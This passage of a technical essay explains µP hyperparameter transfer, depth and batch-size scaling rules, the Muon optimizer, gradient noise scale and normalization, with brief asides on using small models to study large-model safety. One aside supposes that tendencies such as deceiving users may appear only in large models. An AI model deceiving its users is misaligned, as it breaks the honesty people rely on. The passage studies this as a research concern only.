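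The output layer needs smaller starting weights as well as a lower learning rate. It computes a score for each possible next token by summing $n$ signals, and training shifts those signals in line with the layer's weights, so again the changes add up. With weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, the score would shift by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Weights of size $1/n$ prevent this. Attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens with one another, has a similar problem. It multiplies two lists of $d$ numbers term by term, adds up the products and conventionally divides by $\sqrt{d}$, which is the right scaling when the lists are unrelated. Training makes them related, so the sum grows as $d$ and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is no longer enough.

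For a network trained with Adam, the rules come to this:

| Part of the network | Standard rule as width grows | µP rule | µP change from width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and biases | Starting variance and learning rate fixed | The same | None |
| Hidden weights | Variance falls as $1/n$, learning rate fixed | Variance and learning rate both fall as $1/n$ | Both divided by 16 |
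| Output weights | Variance falls as $1/n$, learning rate fixed | Variance falls as $1/n^2$, learning rate as $1/n$ | Variance divided by 256, learning rate by 16 |
| Attention scores | Divide by $\sqrt{d}$ | Divide by $d$ | None if $d$ stays fixed |

For plain SGD the learning rates follow different rules, because the step size depends on the size of the gradient, and the gradients of hidden weights already shrink as $1/n$. In either case the rules only relate one width to another, so a researcher still has to search for a good learning rate at width 256.

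An older proposal, the neural-tangent parameterization, also keeps very wide networks stable and makes them easy to analyze. But the wider the network, the less each hidden signal changes during training. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers stay as they were at their random start, and the network fits the data without learning features, the internal descriptions of the data that a language model depends on. The standard parameterization has the same limit if researchers lower its single learning rate in inverse proportion to width. In both cases, settings found on a narrow network, which does learn features, are a poor guide to a very wide one, which doesn't. Yang and Hu showed that µP is the only rule of its kind under which every layer still learns features at infinite width, and Yang and colleagues argue that it is therefore the only one that allows settings to transfer.

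### What the transferred settings achieved

The best-controlled test was small. Yang and colleagues tuned three settings of a 40-million-parameter Transformer that translates German into English. With the same computing budget, they could run either five trials on the full model or 64 trials on a version a quarter as wide, whose best settings they then transferred to the full model. They repeated both searches 25 times and scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Transfer mostly made the search more reliable. The median search scored 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 without, and the search at the 25th percentile scored 35.27 with transfer and 33.62 without, while the best searches scored nearly the same. When Yang and colleagues copied the small model's settings to the large one without the µP rules, training diverged, meaning that the loss grew out of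 control.

They then tested the method on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, each for a tenth of the full number of training steps. The whole search took about as much computation as training BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, once. With the resulting settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version, and scored slightly higher on two language-understanding tests. The same settings also improved the 110-million-parameter BERT-base.

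The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had the same number of layers and a width of 256, which gave it 40 million parameters. The researchers ran 350 trials of 4 billion tokens each and 117 trials of 16 billion tokens, while the large model was to train on 300 billion. Since the cost of a run is proportional to parameters times tokens, the search cost

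$$\frac{4\times10^{7}\,(350 \times 4\times10^{9} + 117 \times 16\times10^{9})}{6.7\times10^{9} \times 3\times10^{11}} \approx 0.065$$

of the final run, or about 7 percent. One trial on the full model would have cost fifteen times as much as all 467 trials on the small one.

The tuned model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, against 2.03 for a re-run with OpenAI's original settings. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending to a story, it scored 72.0 percent with no examples in the prompt, compared with 67.4 for the published model of the same size and 70.9 for the published model with 13 billion parameters. Across all the tests, it roughly matched the 13-billion model, which needs about twice the computation for the same amount of text. If better settings were the only difference, their benefit would be equivalent to about doubling the computation.

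The settings were not the only difference. The tuned model used relative attention, which keeps track of how far apart tokens are, while the re-run used absolute attention by mistake. Early attempts to train the tuned model also diverged because its settings produced numbers too small for 16-bit arithmetic, so the researchers switched to 32-bit arithmetic but didn't have the resources to repeat the baseline with it. The experiment therefore shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller work well on the large one, but not how much of the improvement came from the settings. The translation test doesn't have this flaw, and its gain was small when the direct search went well.

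Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the benefit of a thorough hyperparameter search, which transfer made possible where developers would otherwise have guessed. Transfer didn't save the cost of 467 trials on the full model, because nobody would have run them.

µP is easy to implement incorrectly because popular software uses the standard rules by default. Yang and colleagues recommend a test called a coordinate check. A researcher builds the same network at several widths, trains each version for a few steps, and records the average size of the signals in every layer. If the signals in a layer grow or shrink steadily with width, that layer has the wrong rule. The check requires no hyperparameter search, and it works on parts of a network that the original paper didn't cover.

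### Depth, batch size and training length

Large models differ from small ones in more than width. Yang and colleagues found that settings also carried over reasonably well to deeper networks, larger batches and longer runs, but only experiments supported this, and some transfers failed. For example, the best size for the starting weights changed with depth.

Later work added a rule for depth. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running signal. A training step changes every block's output, and the changes tend to push the signal the same way, so their total grows with the number of blocks. Depth-µP (2024) and CompleteP (2025), which adapts it to Transformers, prevent this growth by multiplying each block's output by $m^{-\alpha}$ and the learning rate by $m^{\alpha-1}$ when the network becomes $m$ times deeper, where $\alpha$ can be anything from ½ to 1.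 In a network four times as deep with $\alpha = ½$, both are halved, so the total change stays the same ($4 \times ½ \times ½ = 1$). With $\alpha = 1$, each block adds a quarter as much and the learning rate doesn't change, which gives the same total.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) combines the rules for width and depth with rules for batch size and training length into a set called Complete(d)P. CompleteP's developers had reported that transfer got worse at $\alpha = ½$, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that transfer worked at both ends of the range of $\alpha$. They also corrected a small error in how CompleteP treats one of Adam's settings for the embeddings. Without the correction, a thorough coordinate check failed.

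Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple derive their rule for batch size by treating training as a random walk. A gradient computed from a small batch is mostly noise, so with Adam each step is mostly a random move of length $\eta$, and $k$ steps move a weight about $\eta\sqrt{k}$. A batch $\kappa$ times larger gets through the same text in $k/\kappa$ steps, so the learning rate has to rise by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$ to cover the same distance. For example, a batch four times larger needs twice the learning rate. By the same reasoning, training for more steps at a fixed batch size calls for a lower learning rate. When they increased the number of steps by a factor $\kappa$, the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. An earlier team had measured exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 for this effect, so the square root is a reasonable middle value, but the Apple team tested it with only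 one shape of learning-rate schedule.

With these rules in place, they tested whether a small model trains better with more than one learning rate. They gave each type of weight its own learning rate, starting size, weight decay and Adam settings, 79 numbers in all, and tuned them on a model with 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. The best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. They then transferred both sets of settings, without further tuning, to a run that they describe as using about 600 times as many FLOPs. The separate settings were still faster there, by a factor of 1.32.

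The paper describes the large run inconsistently. The text gives a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which needs 420 times the computation, and reports a 27 percent speed-up. One figure caption gives 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens, which by the $6ND$ rule would need nearly 13,000 times the computation. Either way, training speeds up by a factor of about 1.3, less than on the small model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the speed-up shrinks slowly with scale, and they don't know whether the cause is imperfect transfer or something about large networks. Unlike the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, this gain is overstated by a small experiment.

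The search also used a lot of compute. Each trial on the small model took $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, so the full allowance of 5,000 trials comes to about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$, twelve times the compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter run. A speed-up of 1.3 saves 23 percent of a run's compute, so the search would save as much as it used on a single run only if that run would otherwise have taken at least about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, nearly as much as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reusing the settings for many models would help, and so would stopping earlier, since the first half of the search found 99 percent of the improvement. A larger test model might give better settings, but searching on it would take more compute. A learning rate tuned on about 50 million parameters was slightly wrong for a model with 483 million, while one tuned on 136 million was almost exactly right.

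*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends transfer to networks in which signals can take several routes from input to output, including image classifiers as well as Transformers. It counts depth as the number of updates a signal passes through in sequence, so each Transformer block counts twice, and derives a learning rate that falls as depth to the power $-3/2$. Doubling the depth would then cut the learning rate to about 35 percent of its original value. Experiments on several designs gave the predicted exponent. It is much steeper than CompleteP's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues analyze a step of plain gradient descent and shrink the starting weights inside each branch, while CompleteP's rules are for Adam and shrink what each block adds.

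For mixture-of-experts models, Wu and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2026), who vary width, depth, and the number and size of the blocks of weights together, under rules designed for such models. Wu and colleagues also cite Hayou's (2026) proof that in simple linear networks the best learning rate settles to a fixed value as width grows under µP, but can fail to do so under the standard and neural-tangent rules.

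### Does µP work for the reason its inventors gave?

Much of the industry seems to have adopted µP or something like it. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several language models whose published recipes use variants of µP. They also note that Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it used µP, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the 2022 paper. But they argue that µP's central assumption holds only briefly at the start of training.

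The derivation above assumes that a change to the weights lines up with the incoming signals, while the weights themselves do not. This gives the changes an advantage over the weights that grows with width as $\sqrt{n}$. Kosson and colleagues measured this advantage in language models of different widths. It started out larger in the wider networks, as µP predicts, then quickly fell to about one in all of them. They attribute the fall to batches that are large compared with the width of the network, which is normal in practice. A change computed from one example is a scaled copy of that example's signals and lines up with them perfectly, but a change averaged over thousands of examples can't line up well with each of them.

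When width grows from 256 to 4,096, µP makes the starting weights four times smaller and the changes to them sixteen times smaller, so each step changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. This scaling is correct while the changes align with the signals. Once they no longer align, a step must have the same relative size at both widths to have the same effect, so µP makes the wide network learn too slowly.

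Several groups had found that µP transfers the learning rate well only with a particular form of weight decay, called independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues explain why. In the common version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. For reasons related to normalization, the size of a step relative to the weights eventually settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. For a model 16 times wider, µP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the relative step falls to a quarter, as µP intends, but the learning rate transfers badly in longer runs. Independent weight decay also multiplies $\lambda$ by 16, so the relative step settles at the same size at both widths. This gradually cancels µP's correction, and the learning rate transfers well.

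Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP acts mostly as an implicit warmup, limiting the wide network's updates early in training, and they could largely replace it with a stronger ordinary warmup. They also cite Everett and colleagues (2024), who showed that µP's special treatment of the output layer and of attention isn't needed, since settings transfer as well or better with standard initialization and a separate learning rate for each layer.

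The measurements are direct evidence against the original explanation, at least for language models of the size tested, which had about a billion parameters in the main comparison. They don't count against the practical recipe, because Complete(d)P already multiplies the decay on hidden weights by the factor that divides their learning rate, the combination Kosson and colleagues found to work. In a separate test, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tuned a small network of width 48 on an artificial regression task and compared transfer with an exhaustive search at each larger width. Settings rescaled by µP were always close to the best, while unchanged settings did worse as the network grew.

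The theory deserves less credit for the saving than its success suggests. It showed that one learning rate can't suit every layer at every width, which prompted the experiments that led to a working recipe. But part of that recipe came from trial and error and contradicts the theory, and a developer could get most of the benefit from a longer warmup, separate learning rates and the right weight decay.

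### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Researchers who study the safety of large models can rarely afford to train them, so they experiment on small ones and hope that the results carry over. The results may not, partly because settings that suit one size can be wrong for another. Kaplan and colleagues misjudged the best way to split a training budget because of this kind of mistake in their warmup. Under the standard rules, a wider network can even do worse than a narrower one with the same settings, so a researcher who sees a behaviour change with size can't tell whether size or poor tuning caused it.

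Transfer removes much of that doubt. Yang and colleagues trained four-layer GPT-3 models with widths from 256 to 32,768, using identical settings under µP. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, except for a short stretch that the researchers attributed to noise, since they could afford only one run at each width.

Researchers can also use transfer in the other direction, reproducing a large model's training problem in a small model that takes less compute to study. Some Transformers of width 8,192 diverged in the middle of training. Yang and colleagues copied their settings to a network of width 256, which also diverged, and found that its attention scores were growing out of control. They later confirmed the same cause at the larger width. In another project, a 6-billion-parameter language model kept failing partway through training. A 100-million-parameter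 version failed in the same way, and retuning the small version solved the problem. These were engineering faults, but safety researchers could use the same method to reproduce a large model's misbehaviour with less compute, if its training settings caused the misbehaviour.

A filter on a science AI's findings would have trouble separating this use from the saving, because the same table of rules makes a small network comparable with a large one and makes the large one cheap to tune. Releasing only the coordinate check and holding back the table would not help much, because the check shows which layer has the wrong rule, and a competent engineer can adjust that rule until the check passes.

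A small model can't show most of what a large model does. If a network of width 256 behaved just like one of width 4,096, there would be no reason to train the larger one. Yang and colleagues point out that transfer is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a modest width while the trained network keeps improving as it gets wider. They observed this but could not explain it, and they left open where else to expect it. Nobody can therefore tell in advance whether a tendency that worries safety researchers, such as deceiving users, shows up at small widths, as the best learning rate does, or only in large models. Researchers have to test each such tendency at several sizes.

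## Optimizers: from the geometry of weight matrices to Muon

Hyperparameter transfer helps developers set the learning rate for a given optimizer, but they still have to choose the optimizer. For nearly a decade the usual choice for language models was AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly in a separate operation at each step. Since 2025 several developers of large models have switched to Muon, which grew out of a theoretical question about what it means to change a matrix by a small amount. In the first large-scale tests, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the computation. Researchers who tuned AdamW more carefully found a smaller saving, in some cases only about 10 percent.

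### What SGD and Adam do to a weight

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights with small gradients barely move. Most people run it with momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, so the noise from individual batches partly cancels.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

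Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $m_t$ is the average gradient, and $\sqrt{v_t}$ is the gradient's typical size regardless of sign. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, often 0.9 and 0.999, set how many past steps each average covers.

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 3 and another a steady gradient of 0.003. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves the first by 0.03 and the second by 0.00003. Adam moves both by 0.01, the learning rate. If a third weight's gradient keeps flipping between 3 and −3, its $m_t$ stays near zero while $\sqrt{v_t}$ stays near 3, so Adam hardly moves it.

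*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) analyzes Adam with its averaging turned off. When both averaging constants are zero, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is 1 or −1. Each weight therefore moves by exactly $\eta$, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient.

### When is a change to a matrix small?

An optimizer has to limit its steps because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current weights. A sensible rule is to look for the change that lowers the loss most for its size, and the answer depends on how one measures size. Bernstein and Newhouse write the problem for a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G$ as

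$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \ \langle G, \Delta W\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\Delta W\|^2$$

The first term is the predicted change in the loss, found by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the change and adding the products. The second term penalizes the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the steepest-descent step for the chosen norm, or measure of size. If the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the solution is the plain gradient step. If it is the largest entry in absolute value, every entry moves by the same amount, as in Adam without averaging.

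Shuffling a matrix's entries would change neither norm. But the arrangement of the entries affects a layer's output, as it did in the derivation of µP, where aligned terms added up and random ones mostly cancelled. Suppose every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes by 0.001. The changes can produce an output as long as the input vector if they all have the same sign, but at most about 6 percent as long if their signs are random. In both cases, the largest change is 0.001 and the root of the sum of the squared changes is 1.

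The spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, distinguishes the two cases. It is about 1 for the first change and 0.06 for the second. Every matrix stretches its inputs by fixed factors, called singular values, along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. The singular value decomposition, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, separates the directions, in $U$ and $V$, from the factors, in $\Sigma$.

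Suppose the gradient of a small matrix has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1. Under the spectral norm, the penalty depends only on the update's largest stretch. Once the update stretches one direction by 1, stretching the other two by 1 adds no penalty and lowers the predicted loss further. The best update therefore keeps the gradient's directions and replaces 10, 1 and 0.1 with 1, 1 and 1. This update is $UV^\top$, the decomposition without $\Sigma$, and computing it is called orthogonalization.

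A plain gradient step with the same largest stretch has singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The equalized step goes 10 times as far in the middle direction and 100 times as far in the weakest one. Its predicted fall in the loss is only slightly larger, at 11.1 units against 10.1 for the plain step, so any large advantage has to build up over many steps. Keller Jordan, who developed Muon with several colleagues, noticed that the updates from SGD and Adam in Transformers lie almost entirely in a few strong directions. He suspected that the weak directions also matter for learning and that ordinary updates neglect them.

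Bernstein and Newhouse also give a reason for preferring the spectral norm. For a single linear layer with a squared-error loss, they prove that the loss after a change to the weights can't exceed the predicted loss plus a multiple of the change's squared spectral norm. Steepest descent under the spectral norm minimizes this upper bound. The proof covers a system far simpler than a Transformer, and they acknowledge that other architectures require more advanced mathematics.

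### Equalizing the singular values with a polynomial

A full decomposition of every weight matrix at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes as a sequence of matrix polynomials. The simplest version starts with the gradient matrix, divides it by its largest singular value and repeats

$$X_{\text{next}} = \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$$

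In the product $XX^\top X$ the inner singular vectors cancel, leaving $U\Sigma^3V^\top$. The step therefore changes each singular value $x$ to $\tfrac32x - \tfrac12x^3$ and keeps the singular vectors the same. Repeating the step pushes any starting value between 0 and about 1.73 toward 1.

Small singular values rise slowly because each step multiplies them by only 1.5. Jordan and colleagues tuned a longer polynomial, $3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$, which more than triples small values at each step. The table shows how the example's singular values change, starting from 1, 0.1 and 0.01 after the division.

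| Starting value | Simple version, 5 steps | Simple version, 13 steps | Muon's polynomial, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Muon's polynomial produces results anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.2 rather than converging to 1. Jordan and colleagues found that this imprecision did not harm training.

The iteration consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. For a square matrix of width $n$, each of the five steps takes three multiplications of about $2n^3$ operations each, for a total of about $30n^3$. Ordinary training takes about $6n^2$ operations per token for the same matrix, so with a batch of $B$ tokens the iteration increases the computation by a fraction $5n/B$. At width 4,096 and a batch of a million tokens, the increase is about 2 percent.

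Moving data between chips adds to this, since large developers split each matrix across many of them. *MuonBP* reports that the extra communication slows training by 5 to 10 percent compared with AdamW. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports a very small slowdown for two large models on its own hardware and software. Muon uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average for each weight instead of two.

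### From a theory paper to a speed contest

Using the spectral norm is an older idea than Muon. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces it to Carlson and colleagues, who in 2015 used it to train restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network, and then other networks. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. In September 2024 Bernstein and Newhouse showed that Shampoo without its record of past gradients makes exactly the update $UV^\top$. In the example, it multiplies the singular value 10 twice by $100^{-1/4}$, about 0.316, which gives 1. They also listed ways to compute the update with little computation, including the polynomial iteration, which they believed was new until they learned that mathematicians had published it in 1970 and 1971.

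Bernstein and Newhouse sent their paper to Jordan, who ran a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style language model to a set loss in the shortest time. In October 2024 he set a new record by switching from AdamW to Muon, which made training 35 percent faster, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library. The next twelve records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon.

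The contest provides better evidence than most optimizer papers. Muon takes longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much from the same text could have set a new record by switching back to it. But the contest covered only small models and short runs, and Jordan did not know whether Muon would work at large scale.

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, scaled up Muon with two changes, described in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They added weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing so large that each update barely changes them, and adjusted the size of the updates for each matrix. They then used this version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

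Theory supplied Muon's central operation, a reason to expect it to help and an efficient way to compute it. Much of the rest came from experiments. Jordan and colleagues found that Muon works best with momentum, and that averaging the gradients before equalizing the singular values works better than averaging afterwards. They also discarded the theoretical step size. In steepest descent under the spectral norm, the step is proportional to the sum of the gradient's singular values (11.1 in the example), while Muon's step follows a preset learning-rate schedule regardless of the gradient's size.

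The theory correctly predicts, as µP does, that embeddings need different treatment from hidden layers. In practice, developers just use AdamW for embeddings. They also use it for the output layer because it works better there, which the theory doesn't explain.

Theory and practice also differ on how the update should scale with the network's width. PyTorch's implementation offers a choice of rules. For a square matrix, the rule Bernstein derived from the spectral norm multiplies the equalized update by 1 at any width. Moonshot's rule multiplies it by $0.2\sqrt{n}$ at width $n$, which is 3.2 at width 256 and 12.8 at width 4,096. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) explains that Moonshot's rule matches the typical size of an entry to that in AdamW's updates, so that developers can reuse the learning rates they already have. If one learning rate suits both widths under one rule,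 the two widths will therefore need learning rates that differ by a factor of four under the other.

### How much computation Muon saves

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that pretraining accounted for over 95 percent of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, so an optimizer that halved the cost of pretraining would nearly halve the total. In scaling experiments by Liu and colleagues, Muon needed 0.519 times as many FLOPs as AdamW to reach the same loss. They measured this only at the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, whereas their Moonlight model was trained on far more text relative to its size.

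Wen and colleagues suspected that many such claims came from weak baselines. Liu and colleagues had kept settings such as the learning rate and weight decay the same for both optimizers, although even closely related optimizers can need very different values. Wen and colleagues showed that tuning AdamW's learning rate in the popular GPT-3 recipe doubles its speed for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer can therefore appear to double training speed without being any better than a tuned AdamW.

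They compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For models up to about 500 million parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until further changes stopped helping. They judged each run only at its end, because the ranking of two optimizers can change as the learning rate falls. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and other optimizers that work on whole matrices were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

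| Comparison with AdamW | What it measured | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | FLOPs, about 20 tokens per parameter | 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, small models | Tokens, both optimizers tuned | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | Tokens, eight times the Chinchilla amount of text | 1.1 |

The figure of 1.1 is based on token counts, and Wen and colleagues put Muon's extra computation per step at under 10 percent, so the overhead could cancel most of the gain. The result also has two weaknesses. It comes from the largest model trained on the most text, and Muon also did worse relative to other matrix optimizers when text was plentiful, so model size may not be the only cause. Wen and colleagues also extrapolated the largest model's settings from smaller models instead of tuning them directly.

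Other comparisons disagree too. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of about 1.1 to 1.2. A paper titled *Muon* (2025) found a gain of about 2 that grew slightly with model size, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues saw. That paper used Moonshot's rescaling to carry over AdamW's settings, a practice that Wen and colleagues criticize. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two improved versions of Adam beat Muon, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, where the gradients are noisy and extra averaging helps, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

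The careful comparisons make a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 more believable than a gain of 2, at least for models of up to about a billion parameters. It is unclear whether the gain shrinks further in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found a constant gap between Adam and SGD, but this doesn't settle the question because they did not study how Muon scales.

Developers have adopted Muon anyway. Moonshot used a variant, MuonClip, for Kimi K2. Zhipu AI used Muon to pretrain GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Companies with large training bills have good reason to drop an optimizer that doesn't save them money, so their choice is some evidence that Muon does. It doesn't show how much Muon saves, because measuring that would take a second full run with AdamW.

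Muon also seems to help mainly in pretraining. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that in Liu and colleagues' test of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples), Muon did only about as well as AdamW. For one common method of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that Muon took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long.

### How large a batch is worth using

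An older piece of optimizer research helps explain why batch size matters so much in these comparisons. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how far a developer can speed up a run by using more chips to process larger batches. The gradient from one example is the true gradient $g$ plus noise. If the noise has a total variance of $\sigma^2$ across all the weights, averaging over $B$ examples reduces it to $\sigma^2/B$. The noise is then as strong as the true gradient when the batch size is

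$$B^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{|g|^2}$$

They called this number the gradient noise scale. When the batch is far below it, doubling the batch removes a lot of noise and nearly halves the number of steps. When the batch is far above it, the gradient is already accurate, and a larger batch mostly repeats the same information. In their model the number of steps is proportional to $1 + B^*/B$, and the number of examples, which sets the amount of computation, is proportional to $1 + B/B^*$.

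| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Computation, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $B^*/4$ | 5 | 1.25 |
| $B^*$ | 2 | 2 |
| $4B^*$ | 1.25 | 5 |

Increasing the batch size from $B^*$ to $4B^*$ cuts the number of training steps by about 38 percent but takes 2.5 times as much computation. A developer can estimate the noise scale from gradients during a run and use it to choose a batch size without trying many of them. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch for tasks ranging from recognizing handwritten digits to playing Dota 2, and that it rose as the loss fell. OpenAI later used it to guide the choice of batch sizes for GPT-3. This saves computation and time without changing the optimizer. Muon's advantage in tokens stays constant or grows with batch size, according to *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, so Muon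 is most useful to developers who use very large batches to finish sooner.

### Safety uses of optimizer theory

Bernstein and Newhouse present their theory as a way to make training more stable, scalable and fast, and they don't claim it has a safety use. Simon and colleagues argue that any theory of training could help regulators, who need a clear description of what they regulate. That argument would apply to optimizers too, but weakly, since knowing why Muon is fast does little to help predict what a model will do.

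Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, and the optimizer affects which of them a network reaches. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* studies it in Muon. If such work could predict which solution a given optimizer tends to reach, developers could check whether training is likely to produce a simplistic stand-in for the values they meant to teach. So far the research concerns mathematical properties of the weights, such as their norms, and nobody has connected these to a model's values.

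A filter would have to withhold most of this work, because the equation that explains Shampoo is also the main instruction for building Muon. Jordan had a working optimizer within weeks of the paper. Cutting the appendix on polynomial iteration would have done little to prevent this, because the method had been in print for over fifty years. Research on other questions can also lead to the same update. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) studied why small networks sometimes generalize long after they have fitted their training examples, and their remedy for the delay was to make the gradient's singular values equal.

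## Normalization and weight decay: what fixes the size of a learning step

An optimizer and its learning rate determine how far each step moves the weights. The effect of that step on what the network computes also depends on how large the weights already are, because almost every modern network normalizes its internal signals, meaning it rescales them to a fixed size. Engineers adopted normalization because it made training much faster, but for several years they explained its success wrongly. Later explanations led to a few savings, most smaller than a factor of two.

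### What a normalization layer does

Suppose a network's signals for one token are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Layer normalization subtracts their mean, 5, and divides by their standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the signals were ten times larger, the mean would be 50 and the standard deviation 22.4, and the results would be the same. The layer then multiplies each signal by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$, so that the network can still choose a suitable scale:

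$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the example, the root mean square is 5.48, and the results are 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46.

Batch normalization came first. It rescales each signal using its own mean and standard deviation over all the examples in a batch. The four numbers above would then be one signal's values for four different images. After training, the layer uses fixed averages from the training data instead, because a prediction shouldn't depend on which other examples are in the batch.

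### A method that worked for the wrong reason

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the training steps. They argued that each layer normally has to keep adjusting to new inputs, because its inputs come from earlier layers that change at every step. They called this problem internal covariate shift and expected to reduce it by fixing the mean and variance of the inputs.

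Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after each batch-normalization layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The noise made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network with no normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. Adding the same noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training.

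They also measured the shift directly by computing a layer's gradient, updating the layers before it, and computing the gradient again. If normalization reduced the shift, the two gradients should have agreed more closely in normalized networks, but they often agreed less. In a simplified 25-layer network without batch normalization, the gradient barely changed. With batch normalization, the two gradients were almost unrelated, but the network still learned much better.

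Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights move. A gradient then stays accurate over a longer step, so the developer can raise the learning rate. Early in training, gradients measured along the direction of a step varied nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization than without it. Other ways of rescaling the signals smoothed the loss by a similar amount, and networks trained with them performed about as well, even though some made the layer inputs less stable than they were without normalization.

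Most of these measurements come from small image classifiers. Still, the noise experiment is hard to reconcile with the old explanation, because it brings back the supposed problem and the benefit remains. Correcting the explanation saved no computation by itself, because most developers already used batch normalization by then.

### Moving the normalization layer

In Transformers, analysis did change practice. The original design, post-norm, normalizes the running signal each time a block adds its output. A later design, pre-norm, normalizes the copy of the signal that each block takes as input, and normalizes the running signal itself only once, at the end.

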